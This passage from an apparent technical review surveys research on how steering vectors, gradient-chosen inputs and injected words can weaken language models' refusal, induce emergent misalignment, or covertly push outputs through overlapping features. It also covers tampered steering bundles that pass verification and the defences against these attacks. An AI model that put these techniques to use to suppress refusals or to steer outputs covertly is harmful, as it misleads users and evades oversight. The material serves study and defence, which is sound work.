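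The simple contrastive method on Llama-8B shows why an ordinary safety test can mislead. Steering raised the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answered in one test set from 84% to 92%. The model's safety score on direct harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.93, but with jailbreak text it fell from 0.55 to 0.27. The smallest drop with jailbreak text was 0.05, but the method that produced it badly damaged Qwen-7B's fluency and cut its MMLU accuracy by 29 percentage points.

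### Does overlap with refusal explain the damage?

The best evidence that steering can affect a model's safety comes from *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026), which audited contrastive vectors. The paper tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreak templates. Steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the behaviour being steered. Without a jailbreak template, the change was typically under 15 points.

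The labels on the vectors were a poor guide to their effects. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made models answer fewer harmful requests, but it also made the Qwen models refuse more harmless ones. Steering towards self-awareness made models easier to jailbreak.

Li and colleagues then compared each vector with the model's refusal direction, which separates harmful requests the model refuses from harmless ones. In five of the six models, cosine similarity with this direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much steering changed the success of one jailbreak template. In the largest model, each 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a fall of about 19 percentage points in the success rate per unit of steering strength. The smallest model showed no relationship. These correlations are strong, but each model had only a small set of vectors (about nine for the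 smallest model, inferred from its figures).

If overlap with the refusal direction caused the damage, removing that overlap should prevent most of the damage. The team subtracted the part of each vector that lay along this direction, but in the models larger than 3 billion parameters, this typically reduced the average effect on attack success by only 15–25%. On Qwen 14B with one of the templates, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Refusal may depend on several directions, or later layers may recreate the removed part. The similarity may also partly reflect something else the vectors have in common.

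Other results count against using the refusal direction as a safety check. Korznikov and colleagues found that their harmful SAE features had almost no overlap with the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to that direction and its measured effect on refusal. The studies used different kinds of vectors, models and tests, which may explain some of the disagreement. A developer might reasonably treat a large overlap as a warning, but a small overlap is not evidence that a vector is safe.

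*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) presents a method that learns which part of a steering vector to remove so that the model stays safe and the vector keeps its intended effect. The method does not require choosing the harmful direction in advance.

### Steering with vectors from a misaligned model

Earlier research found that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could have the same effect without changing the deployed model's weights. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on insecure code, took the average difference between its activations and the original's, and steered the original with that difference.

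On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent harmful answers to 0% of requests before steering and 23% after it. The fine-tuned copy did so for 20%. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rates were 58% for the steered model and 22% for the fine-tuned one. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the change depended on which vectors were used.

Cao and colleagues also varied the steering strength on Qwen3.5-27B. The rate of coherent harmful answers was 0.3% at the weakest setting, 37% at a moderate one and 0% at the strongest. At the strongest setting, only 4 of the model's 313 replies were coherent enough to count, so the drop to 0% reflects incoherence rather than a return to safe behaviour.

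This is good evidence that a vector from one narrow subject can weaken refusal on many others. It is weaker evidence of emergent misalignment in the original sense, which researchers identified through open-ended questions that didn't ask for anything harmful. A model can give disturbing answers to such questions and still refuse harmful requests. Both benchmarks Cao and colleagues used consist of harmful requests, so their results are hard to tell apart from an ordinary loss of refusal.

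### Steering often fails

Contrastive vectors can weaken refusal by accident, and they often fail to produce the behaviour their user wants. Braun and colleagues tested them on Llama-2-7B with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a chatbot's attitudes and personality. The vectors worked on average, but they made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Ong and colleagues failed to find a reliable vector for 15 to 20 of their 67 behaviours, depending on the model.

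The success of steering is partly predictable. In Braun and colleagues' tests, steering worked best when the activation differences for individual examples pointed the same way, and when examples with and without the behaviour formed separate groups along the steering vector. Bas and Novak found that the size of the average difference between the two groups did not predict success. These results are compatible, because the average difference can be large even when the individual differences point in many directions.

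Bas and Novak also compared steering with telling the same model how to behave. The table gives average scores out of 100 for how well the replies showed the intended behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
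| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering made replies much less coherent than prompting did, even where it was as effective as prompting. Across all the behaviours, coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and steered replies often drifted off the question.

These limits apply to attackers too. Someone who wants every user to receive the same false claim about a named person would probably do better with a system prompt, because steering seems better at changing a model's dispositions than at supplying facts. An attacker who steers more strongly to get a reliable effect risks producing visibly broken replies.

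An attacker who only needs occasional success can tolerate a method that often fails. They can also try many steering vectors on a private copy of an open model and keep the best. Some behaviours that an attacker might want also respond well to steering. Bas and Novak used steering to raise scores for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, by more than 60 points over prompting.

### Accidental harm and deliberate covert use

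Most of these studies are about accidents. Ong and colleagues describe a developer who causes harm while trying to improve something else. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the attacker could write prompts but had no access to the steering. Some experiments in *The Rogue Scalpel* take an attacker's point of view, but they measure how many harmful requests a model answers, not whether anyone would notice the steering.

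As with the backdoor described earlier, a harmful answer to a harmful request doesn't deceive the person who asked for it. None of these studies tested concealment, which would require asking an ordinary question and checking whether the user, or a reviewer who sees only the reply, can tell that someone has changed the answer.

Cao and colleagues came closest to measuring concealment. They scored harmful replies for stray programming content, a possible sign of the vector's origin. On StrongREJECT, this score averaged 40 out of 100 for Qwen3.5-27B after fine-tuning and 11 after steering. The steered replies had fewer clues to the cause, but users could still see the harmful content.

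Korznikov and colleagues tested steering on a real service, Goodfire's API, which the company has since withdrawn. They steered Llama3.1-8B using a feature labelled "brand identity". The model answered two harmful requests, but the steering left more visible signs in this test. One reply opened with a disclaimer, and the other presented its content as fiction.

The studies of accidental side effects are also relevant to deliberate attacks. They show that a steering vector with a harmless label can have its advertised effect and also do something its user never asked for. An attacker could search for a vector with the side effect they want, rather than coming across one by chance as a developer does.

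## Using gradients to find influential changes

Finding a steering vector with a particular side effect by trial and error is slow, because each candidate needs its own test. Someone with the model's weights can instead compute a gradient, which estimates the effect of every small change at once and so shows which ones are worth testing.

### Ranking small changes

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = 6x_1 - x_1^2 + 3x_2$ has gradient $(6 - 2x_1,\ 3)$, which equals $(4, 3)$ at the point $(1, 1)$. The first-order approximation estimates the change in $f$ as the dot product of the gradient and the step. For steps of equal size, it ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$ because 4 is larger than 3.

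| Size of step | Predicted effect of raising $x_1$ | Actual effect of raising $x_1$ | Effect of raising $x_2$ (predicted and actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 12 |

The ranking is right for small steps but wrong for any step larger than 1. The prediction fails because the slope in $x_1$ falls as $x_1$ rises, and its error for $x_1$ is the square of the step.

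Probabilities cause a similar problem because they can't go above 100%. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 50%, and a steering vector raises the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no") by 1 for each unit of strength. One unit raises the probability to 73%, close to the gradient's estimate of 75%. Four units raise it to 98%, but the gradient's estimate is 150%.

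In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured this flattening in Llama-3.1-8B. They steered the model towards personas such as a narcissist and asked it yes-or-no questions. At low steering strengths, the probability of an answer that fitted the persona changed roughly in proportion to the strength. At higher strengths the effect tapered off, and at very high strengths more steering no longer reliably increased the behaviour.

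### The token gradient direction

A gradient can also show how to change a token's embedding so that a later activation points further in a chosen direction. Gong and colleagues call the result the token gradient direction. They take the activation $a_{\ell,i}$ of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, compute its dot product with a chosen vector $v$, and differentiate that number with respect to the token's embedding $e_i$. Then they scale the result to length one:

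$$g_{\ell,i} = \frac{\partial\,(a_{\ell,i} \cdot v)}{\partial e_i}, \qquad \hat{g}_{\ell,i} = \frac{g_{\ell,i}}{\|g_{\ell,i}\|_2}$$

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, $(e_1, e_2)$, and the dot product with $v$ equals $e_1 e_2$. For a token with the embedding $(3, 4)$, the gradient is $(4, 3)$ and the token gradient direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$. For a token with the embedding $(0, 2)$, the gradient is $(2, 0)$ and the direction is $(1, 0)$. The same $v$ can therefore give different directions for different tokens. In a real model, the direction also depends on the earlier tokens, because attention mixes them in.

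An SAE direction, by contrast, is the same for every text. It describes how a feature appears in the activations at one layer, while a token gradient direction describes a change at the input. If $v$ is an SAE direction and the layers between the input and that layer acted like a single matrix $J$, the gradient would be $J^{\top}v$. The two directions would match only if $J^{\top}$ left the direction of $v$ unchanged.

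Computing a token gradient direction requires the model's weights but not a trained SAE, so researchers can use gradients on models that have no published SAE. Gong and colleagues also steered models with vectors built from gradients, and the next section compares the results with those of feature steering.

### Choosing a change and delivering it

An attacker can compute a gradient using only a downloaded copy of an open model. How they then deliver the change depends on whether it alters activations or text.

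An attacker can change a deployed model's activations only while it runs, so they need the access of an operator, an insider or a supplier of steering files. If they change the text instead, they need white-box access only while choosing it, and can then deliver it through a chat window, a web page or an email.

An attacker can gain some control over a model's activations without access to the server if the system feeds the model vectors computed from documents or images the attacker controls. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) points to retrieval systems that encode documents as vectors and pass them directly to the model, and to models that convert images into vectors.

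### How much one activation can control

Fort measured how much of a model's output someone could dictate by changing the activations of a few input tokens, just after the embedding step. The targets were random sequences of tokens, which the model had to produce exactly. In eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the longest sequence that succeeded half the time grew in proportion to the number of input tokens changed:

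$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

Here $a$ is the number of input tokens whose activations change, and $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that each of them controls. $\kappa$ was about 24 for Pythia-70M and 128 for Pythia-1.4B, two small research models. Changing only a fraction $f$ of the numbers in each activation, or requiring one change to work for $n$ different texts and targets at once, reduced the number of controlled output tokens to $\kappa f a / n$, as expected.

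Fort explained $\kappa$ by counting bits. An activation in Pythia-70M has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so perfect control would determine about 525 tokens. The measured figure was 24, so controlling one bit of output took about 22 bits of input. This ratio stayed between 15 and 25 across the Pythia models, although the largest had 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. It reached 49 in another model family.

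Replacing input tokens gave far less control. With a simple search on Pythia-70M, Fort had to replace about eight input tokens to dictate one output token, so changing a token's activation was about 200 times as powerful as replacing the token. Fort concluded that tokenisation is in some sense a strong defence because it limits users to a fixed vocabulary, but a better search might need fewer replacements.

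The activation changes worked equally well with up to 100 unrelated tokens between the change and the output, and after 2,000 tokens one activation could still determine about eight output tokens. But Fort put no limit on the size of the changes, so the experiments measured how much control is possible, not whether a monitor would detect them.

Later work on compressing text found even more capacity in larger models. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a single input vector for each text without changing the model's weights. With one vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens with over 99% accuracy. The method worked equally well on fan fiction that appeared after the model's release, so the model hadn't simply memorised the passages. For random words, the limit fell to 792 tokens, because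 the vector has to supply whatever the model can't predict by itself and random words are much less predictable than prose.

These results also qualify Fort's finding that control depends mainly on the length of the activation vector. Kuratov and colleagues fitted 139 tokens of random words into one Pythia-1.4B vector and 316 into one Llama-3.2-1B vector, although both models use vectors of 2,048 numbers.

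In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) used two trained vectors to make a language model produce hundreds of accurate tokens in a single pass, without feeding each token back into the model. They also found that many different vectors produce the same text, so a blocklist of known vectors would be easy to get around. The vectors don't correspond to real text, so nobody could type them into a chat window.

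### Why text is harder to change

With continuous numbers, someone can take a small step, recompute the gradient and correct course, but text can't be changed in small steps. Suppose the function in the table above depends on a token whose embedding is $(1, 1)$, and the only possible replacements are at $(5, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$. The gradient predicts gains of 16 and 6, but the actual gains are 0 and 6, so the gradient ranks the wrong replacement first.

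*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, measured how much this restriction reduces the effect. It used gradients to search for short strings that have the same effect as a steering vector when added to a prompt. One steering vector made models answer in German. At a moderate steering strength, strings of real tokens produced German replies to 53% of prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 80% on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 97% and 93% for input vectors that could take any value. At a higher strength, the unrestricted vectors did worse than real tokens on Qwen3-1.7B, which often returned an empty reply. Replacing each unrestricted vector with the nearest real token gave strings that produced no German replies.

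Strings chosen this way are often unreadable, because the search rewards their effect on the model and not whether neighbouring words make sense together. A defender can use this. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigned to each token given the ones before it. The perplexity would be 20 if every token had a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if every token had a probability of 1 in 5,000. A filter blocks or flags text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

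The filter should score short stretches of text separately. Suppose a message contains 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 and 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20. The perplexity of the whole message is only about 35, but a filter that scores 20 tokens at a time would find the odd stretch easily. The threshold also has to allow for harmless text that looks unusual, such as serial numbers or computer code.

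Defenders can also detect such text from the model's activations. *Between the Bars* (2024) compared gradient-chosen jailbreaks with prompts of very similar meaning and found that the jailbreaks were far from the model's usual inputs. Even methods without labelled examples could separate the two groups by their activations.

Neither result helps against fluent text. Akar used other language models to rewrite finished strings for the German task as readable prose. On Gemma-2-2B, the effect persisted for 70% of prompts with one rewriting model and for none with another. On Llama-3.2-3B, it persisted for 93%. German is an easy case because anyone can ask for it in plain words.

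### Can text do what steering does?

If text could reproduce any steering vector, an outsider could do as much as an insider. The evidence that text and steering vectors are interchangeable is strongest for simple behaviours.

Bigelow and colleagues argue that steering and examples in a prompt both change how strongly a model favours a concept, such as a persona. In their account, steering changes the model's starting assumption, and each example adds evidence. The two effects add up in the log-odds of an answer that fits the concept:

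$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + s\alpha + \gamma N^{k}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples, and $b$, $s$, $\gamma$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the model's answers. The exponent $k$ is below 1, so each new example adds less than the last. With made-up values of $b = -4$, $s = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, an unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach a probability of 50%. A steering strength of 1 reduces that to four, so steering replaces 12 examples.

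For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions of Llama-3.1-8B's average answers had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. This is good evidence that the two methods can substitute for each other on yes-or-no questions about a persona. However, the formula fits averages better than individual answers and covers only a limited range of strengths. Some models, such as Phi-4-mini, barely responded to the steering vectors.

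Akar tested more directly whether input strings can replace a steering vector. At the higher steering strength, the strings made four small models answer in German for 87–100% of 30 prompts. The vector itself did so for 90% when Akar applied it at a few token positions before the reply.

For refusal, the strings only partly matched the vector. On Gemma-2-2B, the strings led to harmful answers for 27% of 22 harmful requests, against 50% for the vector. A looser test counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. It gave 91% for the strings and 82% for the vector, but many of the replies it counted did not give the harmful content.

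Strings for weakening refusal also transferred poorly. Akar took strings that worked across many requests and tried them on other models from the same families. In most of these tests, 10% or fewer of the replies were harmful. An attacker who prepares text on one open model therefore can't count on it working against another. Akar tested only two behaviours on small models, mostly with a single run each, so the results for other behaviours could be quite different.

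Even when text and steering produce the same behaviour, the activations differ. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce, because prompts can produce only a limited set of activations. If a model's activation were a single number, for example, and its only three possible prompts gave 1, 2.5 and 7, steering the first prompt would match another only by adding exactly 1.5 or 6. A vector chosen for some other purpose has essentially no chance of doing so. The proof also covers vectors made from average differences between texts. Even a vector built to match another prompt at one token almost surely fails to match it at the next.

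Mishra and colleagues also measured the distance between steered activations and those produced by real prompts, in three models with up to about a billion parameters. The real prompt closest to a steered activation was usually the original prompt, which produced the unsteered reply. Adding examples of the steered behaviour to the prompt made the model behave more like the steered version but moved its activations further from the steered ones.

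They conclude that success with steering is not evidence that a prompt could do the same, and they dispute that steering and examples work in the same way inside the model. The first conclusion is sound, so developers need to test steering and prompts separately. But the proof concerns exact matches, and different activations can lead to the same reply. The proof is therefore compatible with Akar's results and doesn't rule out text that has a similar effect to steering.

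Zhu and Zhu (2026) proved in *One Token Can Be Enough* that, under certain conditions, changing the vector of one existing token can give a single attention head exactly the same output as adding a token to the prompt. This is compatible with Mishra and colleagues' findings, because many different activations can give one head the same output. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the match became less accurate as the number of added or steered tokens grew. Zhu and Zhu don't claim that the two methods are equivalent when a model generates text freely.

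A prompt acts only at the start of a conversation, so they also tested whether steering could work when applied only there. Across four models and five tasks, steering only the last token of the prompt often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the models' general abilities. In some tests, it still affected the format of the final answer after a long stretch of unsteered reasoning. A defender who checks for added vectors only while the model writes its reply would miss this kind of steering.

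## Steering one concept through an unrelated one: an experiment with three methods

Steering vectors, gradients and text can all push a model towards the same words, so researchers can compare them on the same target. Gong and colleagues did this in 2025, but required each push to come from a concept unrelated in meaning to the target. If such a push works, someone could promote place names with a steering vector labelled "surnames", and a reviewer who read the label would see no reason to object.

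### The hypothesis and the test

The idea relies on interference. If a surname feature and a place feature have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 4 units along the surname direction also raises the place reading by 2, which may make the model more likely to name a city.

Gong and colleagues looked for such pairs in Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, two small research models with public SAEs of 32,768 features each. For every token in each model's vocabulary, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote three unfinished sentences that the token would naturally complete, giving 150,000 prompts per model.

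To separate meaning from overlap, the team had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature and grouped features with similar descriptions. They paired each target only with features from other groups, then sorted the pairs by cosine similarity into four bands of width 0.1 up to 0.4 and a fifth for higher values. Only a small share of features had any partner above 0.4, and most of those partners were close in meaning. Strong overlap between unrelated concepts is therefore rare, and an attacker would have to search for it.

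The outcome was a change in the model's ten most likely next tokens. One of the four measures adds up how close these tokens are to the target, weighted by probability:

$$c = \sum_{t \in \text{top 10}} p_t\, s_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, and $s_t$ is the highest cosine similarity between its embedding and that of any word on the target's list. Suppose "our" has a probability of 50% and a similarity of 0.1 to place names, and "London" has a probability of 10% and a similarity of 1. Together they contribute $0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15$. If steering moves 10 percentage points from "our" to "London", they contribute $0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24$, so the effect is $0.24 - 0.15 = 0.09$.

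This measure covers only the candidates for a single word, so a model could score well on it and still give the same advice over a whole reply. Two of the other measures compare rankings but ignore the sign of the correlation, so a reversed ranking scores as well as a matching one.

The steering effects also look larger because the team tried many steering strengths on each sentence and kept the best result. If three strengths changed a score by −2, 0 and +2 by chance, the average effect would be zero but the best would be +2. A random baseline given the same choice of strengths makes the comparison fair, but the size of the effect is still a best case.

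The team also excluded cases where the output moved closer to the interfering concept than to the target. Such cases should be common, since the surname reading in the example above rises twice as much as the place reading. The averages therefore omit failures that an attacker would have to deal with.

The paper's main text lists 450 target features for GPT-2-Small and 1,200 for Pythia-70M, but its appendix reverses these numbers. The appendix is probably right, because the revised version of the paper also has the larger sample for GPT-2-Small.

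### Feature directions and gradients

Steering along an unrelated feature moved the output towards the target, and the effect grew with interference. In one example on Pythia-70M, the target concept was places and the steering vector came from a feature for surnames. For a sentence about where "we" would go next week, the probability of "Berlin" rose by 2.5 percentage points and that of "London" by 1.2.

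Another published example is less convincing. The team targeted expressions of sadness by steering GPT-2-Small along a feature for good or bad outcomes. After a sentence about a woman hearing bad news, "grateful", "blessed" and "excited" entered the model's top ten predictions, while "bad" and "guilty" dropped out, so the model became more cheerful. This probably registered as progress on the measure because words for opposite emotions often have similar embeddings.

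Effects were much weaker on GPT-2-Small than on Pythia-70M. *Signal in the Noise*, the revised version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, first removed targets that barely responded even to their own feature direction. This made the average effect about five times as large on Pythia-70M and a hundred times as large on GPT-2-Small. The weak average had come largely from these unresponsive targets.

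Vectors built from token gradients worked better than feature directions on GPT-2-Small. On Pythia-70M, however, the relationship between interference and effect flattened. Gong and colleagues suggest that gradients don't depend on the overlap an SAE measures. If so, the success of a gradient vector is poor evidence for the interference hypothesis.

The most striking gradient result came from Llama-3.1-8B, where vectors derived from a single interfering feature brought more target words into the top ten in over 95% of cases, across about 100 sentences for each kind of target. In one example, the probability of "Switzerland" as a holiday destination rose by 16 percentage points. The team gives no success rate for random vectors for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the success depended on interference.

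This is a white-box attack because it needs Llama's gradients and a way to change its activations. *Signal in the Noise* classes it as black-box because it needs no SAE for Llama. The paper's abstract describes transfer to larger models "without access to model internals", but of the methods tested on those models, only injected words fit that description.

The revised paper also tests, on a small scale, whether the steering would show up in ordinary use. The team took 174 vectors that promoted places in Llama-3.1-8B, reduced them to a quarter of their original strength and gave the steered model 500 questions from HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible ending to a passage. Steering lowered accuracy from 77.2% by an average of 2.77%. Some vectors that reduced accuracy by less than 1% still changed the predictions; with one of them, "Paris" reached 13% as the location of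 a dream café.

This is evidence that some vectors are covert on one general test. The study didn't test concealment.

### Injected words

For the third method, the team put a few words in front of each sentence and counted how often a word of the target type entered the top ten. The injected words contained no instruction and came from features that overlapped with the target. For the two larger models, the team used only words that both small models had in common (193 for locations). They drew words 100 times for each sentence and reported the success rate over all the draws. These figures are the cleanest evidence in the study because they don't depend on picking the best result.

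| Target | Model | Target's own words | High interference | Low interference | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Pythia-70M | 49.7% | 31.1% | 21.8% | 22.9% |
| Locations | GPT-2-Small | 39.9% | 19.1% | 14.7% | 13.5% |
| Locations | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.6% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 20.3% |
| Locations | Gemma-2-9B | 39.2% | 26.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| "Hate" or "love" | Pythia-70M | 23.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
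| "Hate" or "love" | GPT-2-Small | 38.1% | 10.3% | 7.3% | 6.2% |
| "Hate" or "love" | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1% | 11.2% | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| "Hate" or "love" | Gemma-2-9B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 7.3% | 7.0% |

High-interference words beat random words in every row, by 2 to 11 percentage points. The same pattern appeared in two larger models from different companies, which is evidence of transfer because nobody had looked inside those models to choose the words.

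The effect is too small to give an attacker much control. A word can enter the top ten and still be unlikely. In one example on Llama-3.1-8B, injection added 1.1 percentage points to the probability of "Paris". The second target also combines opposites, since raising either "hate" or "love" counts as a success. Someone trying to turn readers against a product would need to control which one appeared.

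The random words may not be a fair comparison either. Gong and colleagues note that many high-interference tokens resemble punctuation, such as line breaks. Such tokens could change what a model predicts next for reasons unrelated to places or emotions, so a better baseline would compare them with other punctuation.

The revised paper counted words that entered the top 30 instead of the top ten, pooled words from the two small models instead of using only those found in both, and added Llama-3.1-70B.

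The team tested eight kinds of word and found strong transfer for three, but not for people, animals, emotions, colours or times. For people, high-interference words succeeded only slightly more often than random ones: 19.2% against 16.9% on Llama-3.1-8B, 25.4% against 25.0% on Gemma-2-9B, and 21.9% against 19.6% on Llama-3.1-70B. For emotions, they did slightly worse than random words on Llama-3.1-8B, at 27.9% against 29.4%. On Gemma-2-9B, animal names brought other animal words into the top 30 only 26.1% of the time, compared with 38.5% for random words, which casts doubt on the measure itself.

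The team released its code, evaluation scripts and synthetic data but withheld the full list of directions that the two small models share, because the overlaps seemed to carry over between models. They argued that publishing the list would make the weakness easier to exploit, and that other researchers could check the findings without it. Withholding the list slows misuse but doesn't prevent it, since the SAEs used to produce it are public.

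### Neurons that respond to many concepts

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Gong and colleagues identified the neurons most closely aligned with each group of features in the two small models, then counted the groups linked to each neuron. Fewer than 5% of the neurons in a layer had strong links to several groups, but a few "super-neurons" had links to more than 500.

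The team then suppressed or amplified neurons and measured how far the output moved towards the concepts linked to them. Neurons linked to more concepts generally had larger effects. Super-neurons were an exception. Amplifying them changed the output far more than amplifying other neurons did, but switching them off had less effect than switching off neurons linked to few concepts.

One possible explanation is that other neurons can make up for a missing super-neuron, while nothing cancels out an amplified one. Vector size could also matter, because a neuron that writes large vectors to the residual stream may both align with many features and change the output more when amplified. Because of this asymmetry, a defender who tests neurons only by switching them off could miss the ones most useful for manipulation.

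### Were the concepts really unrelated?

The claim of covert control depends on the two concepts being unrelated, but some of the published pairs are related. For example, the vector that promoted "Switzerland" came from a feature for "the world and its various aspects", which is obviously related to countries.

The revised paper tested this by asking two language models whether the overlapping pairs were related. DeepSeek-V3 found a connection in 9.5% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 26.8%. They agreed on 81% of pairs, but much of that agreement would occur by chance because both usually answered "unrelated". Both models judged more than 70% of pairs unrelated. On its ICLR poster, *Signal in the Noise* interprets this as a sign that models learn meaningful associations they can't put into words, and gives the example of steering a sentence about a new recipe with a "Beethoven" feature.

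Shared spelling is a simpler explanation for some pairs, such as one that joined playing cards to an economist called Card. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that 18–32% of the active SAE features in each layer of GPT-2 failed to distinguish between senses of the same word. One feature responded similarly to 232 words with several meanings, including "foot", "church" and "cell". Overlap from shared spelling can still be useful to an attacker.

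Ordinary association may also explain part of the injection result. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) showed that irrelevant details in a prompt influenced what 13 models wrote next, an effect they called semantic leakage. *Guilt by Association* (2026) found that the effect persisted when the detail was about somebody else. For example, telling a model that Henry likes koalas affected its guess about Michael's favourite food. An injected word could also influence the output through a loose association that the filter for related meanings had missed.

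Researchers also disagree about whether interference has any structure to exploit. A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes the connections that interference creates between features as "essentially noise" whose removal would not make the model perform worse. Gong and colleagues, however, argue that overlaps shared by different models can't be accidents of training.

Both could be partly right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes experiments on toy models in which attacks transferred between separately trained models 5% of the time at first, rising to 98% as correlations in the training data forced the models to arrange their features in similar ways. Models trained on similar text could therefore share overlaps that serve no purpose. The survey adds that the link between superposition and vulnerability is much less certain in real networks,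 where researchers can't count the features directly.

### Later work on larger models

No independent team appears to have repeated the three-way comparison, but later studies have tested parts of the hypothesis. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) supports the idea that overlap predicts side effects. The researchers replaced features for harmful Vietnamese text with their Chinese counterparts in a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model. The Llama model, where the cosine similarity between the two languages' features was 0.03, kept writing Vietnamese. The Gemma model (0.22) drifted slightly, and the Qwen model (0.81) switched language completely. However, the study covered only three models, and the two languages are related concepts.

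Evidence on links between numbers and animals is less favourable. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) told Llama models that they loved a particular number and measured how this changed their favourite animal. The overlap between the number's and the animal's vectors in the output vocabulary predicted the effect only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.11 in the 70B model. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) found that in Llama-3.2-1B such links appeared for owls and eagles only after training to follow instructions, and not at all for cats or dogs. At least some overlaps therefore depend on how a model is trained, which limits how far an attacker can rely on them in a different model.

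If overlap does cause unwanted effects, developers could try to remove it through training. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf propose constraining a model's features to be almost at right angles, so that changing one has little effect on the rest.

Text alone has produced much larger effects. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, studied prompts containing many small, irrelevant choices, such as how to phrase each sentence of an unrelated story. Each choice barely affected the answer, but the effects roughly added up in the log-odds. Ten choices that each add 0.5, for example, move an answer's probability from 50% to 99.3%. Rewording such a story changed Qwen3-8B's answer to a moral question from "no" with 94% probability to "yes" with 99.93%.

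The effect appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters, and prompts chosen for one model often shifted other models' answers in the same direction. Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured only the models' answers, so their results don't show whether feature overlap is the cause. Each reworded sentence is readable and keeps its meaning, so a perplexity filter would probably miss many of these prompts. But the three test questions were a choice between two numbers, a moral dilemma and whether the model is conscious. Each offered two answers and had no agreed correct one. A model may be much harder to influence when it has strong evidence for one answer.

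## Tampered steering vectors and how to vet them

The surname vector that promoted place names relied on an overlap that already existed in the model. Someone who publishes a steering vector can also create an overlap on purpose. In June 2026, Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed that a vector advertised as making a model reply in Spanish could also make it answer harmful requests. This was possible even when the user had the texts used to build the vector and could check how it was made.

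### A download that passes every check

The study considers a user who downloads a bundle from the small market in shared steering vectors. The bundle contains the contrasting texts, the vector computed from them, a suggested steering strength and a certificate that the vector matches the texts. A careful user recomputes the vector, gets the same numbers and finds nothing objectionable in the texts, but the steered model still answers ordinary questions in Spanish.

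The attacker had made small wording changes to the texts, which made the vector also suppress refusal. Suppose a vector has two numbers, the first for how far it pushes the model away from refusing and the second for how far towards Spanish. The original texts give $(0, 3)$ and the altered texts give $(2, 3)$. Anyone who recomputes the vector from the altered texts gets $(2, 3)$ again, so the certificate is valid. Testing with ordinary questions reveals only the push towards Spanish, because the model wouldn't have refused them anyway.

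The certificate proves that someone did the arithmetic correctly on a particular set of texts, but, like a digital signature, it can't show what else those texts do to the model.

### How much harm the altered vectors did

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with vectors for four behaviours: replying in Spanish, in French, in lower case and in bold. For each of the eight combinations of model and behaviour, they made three tampered datasets of 40 texts. Three language models judged the replies to harmful requests by majority vote.

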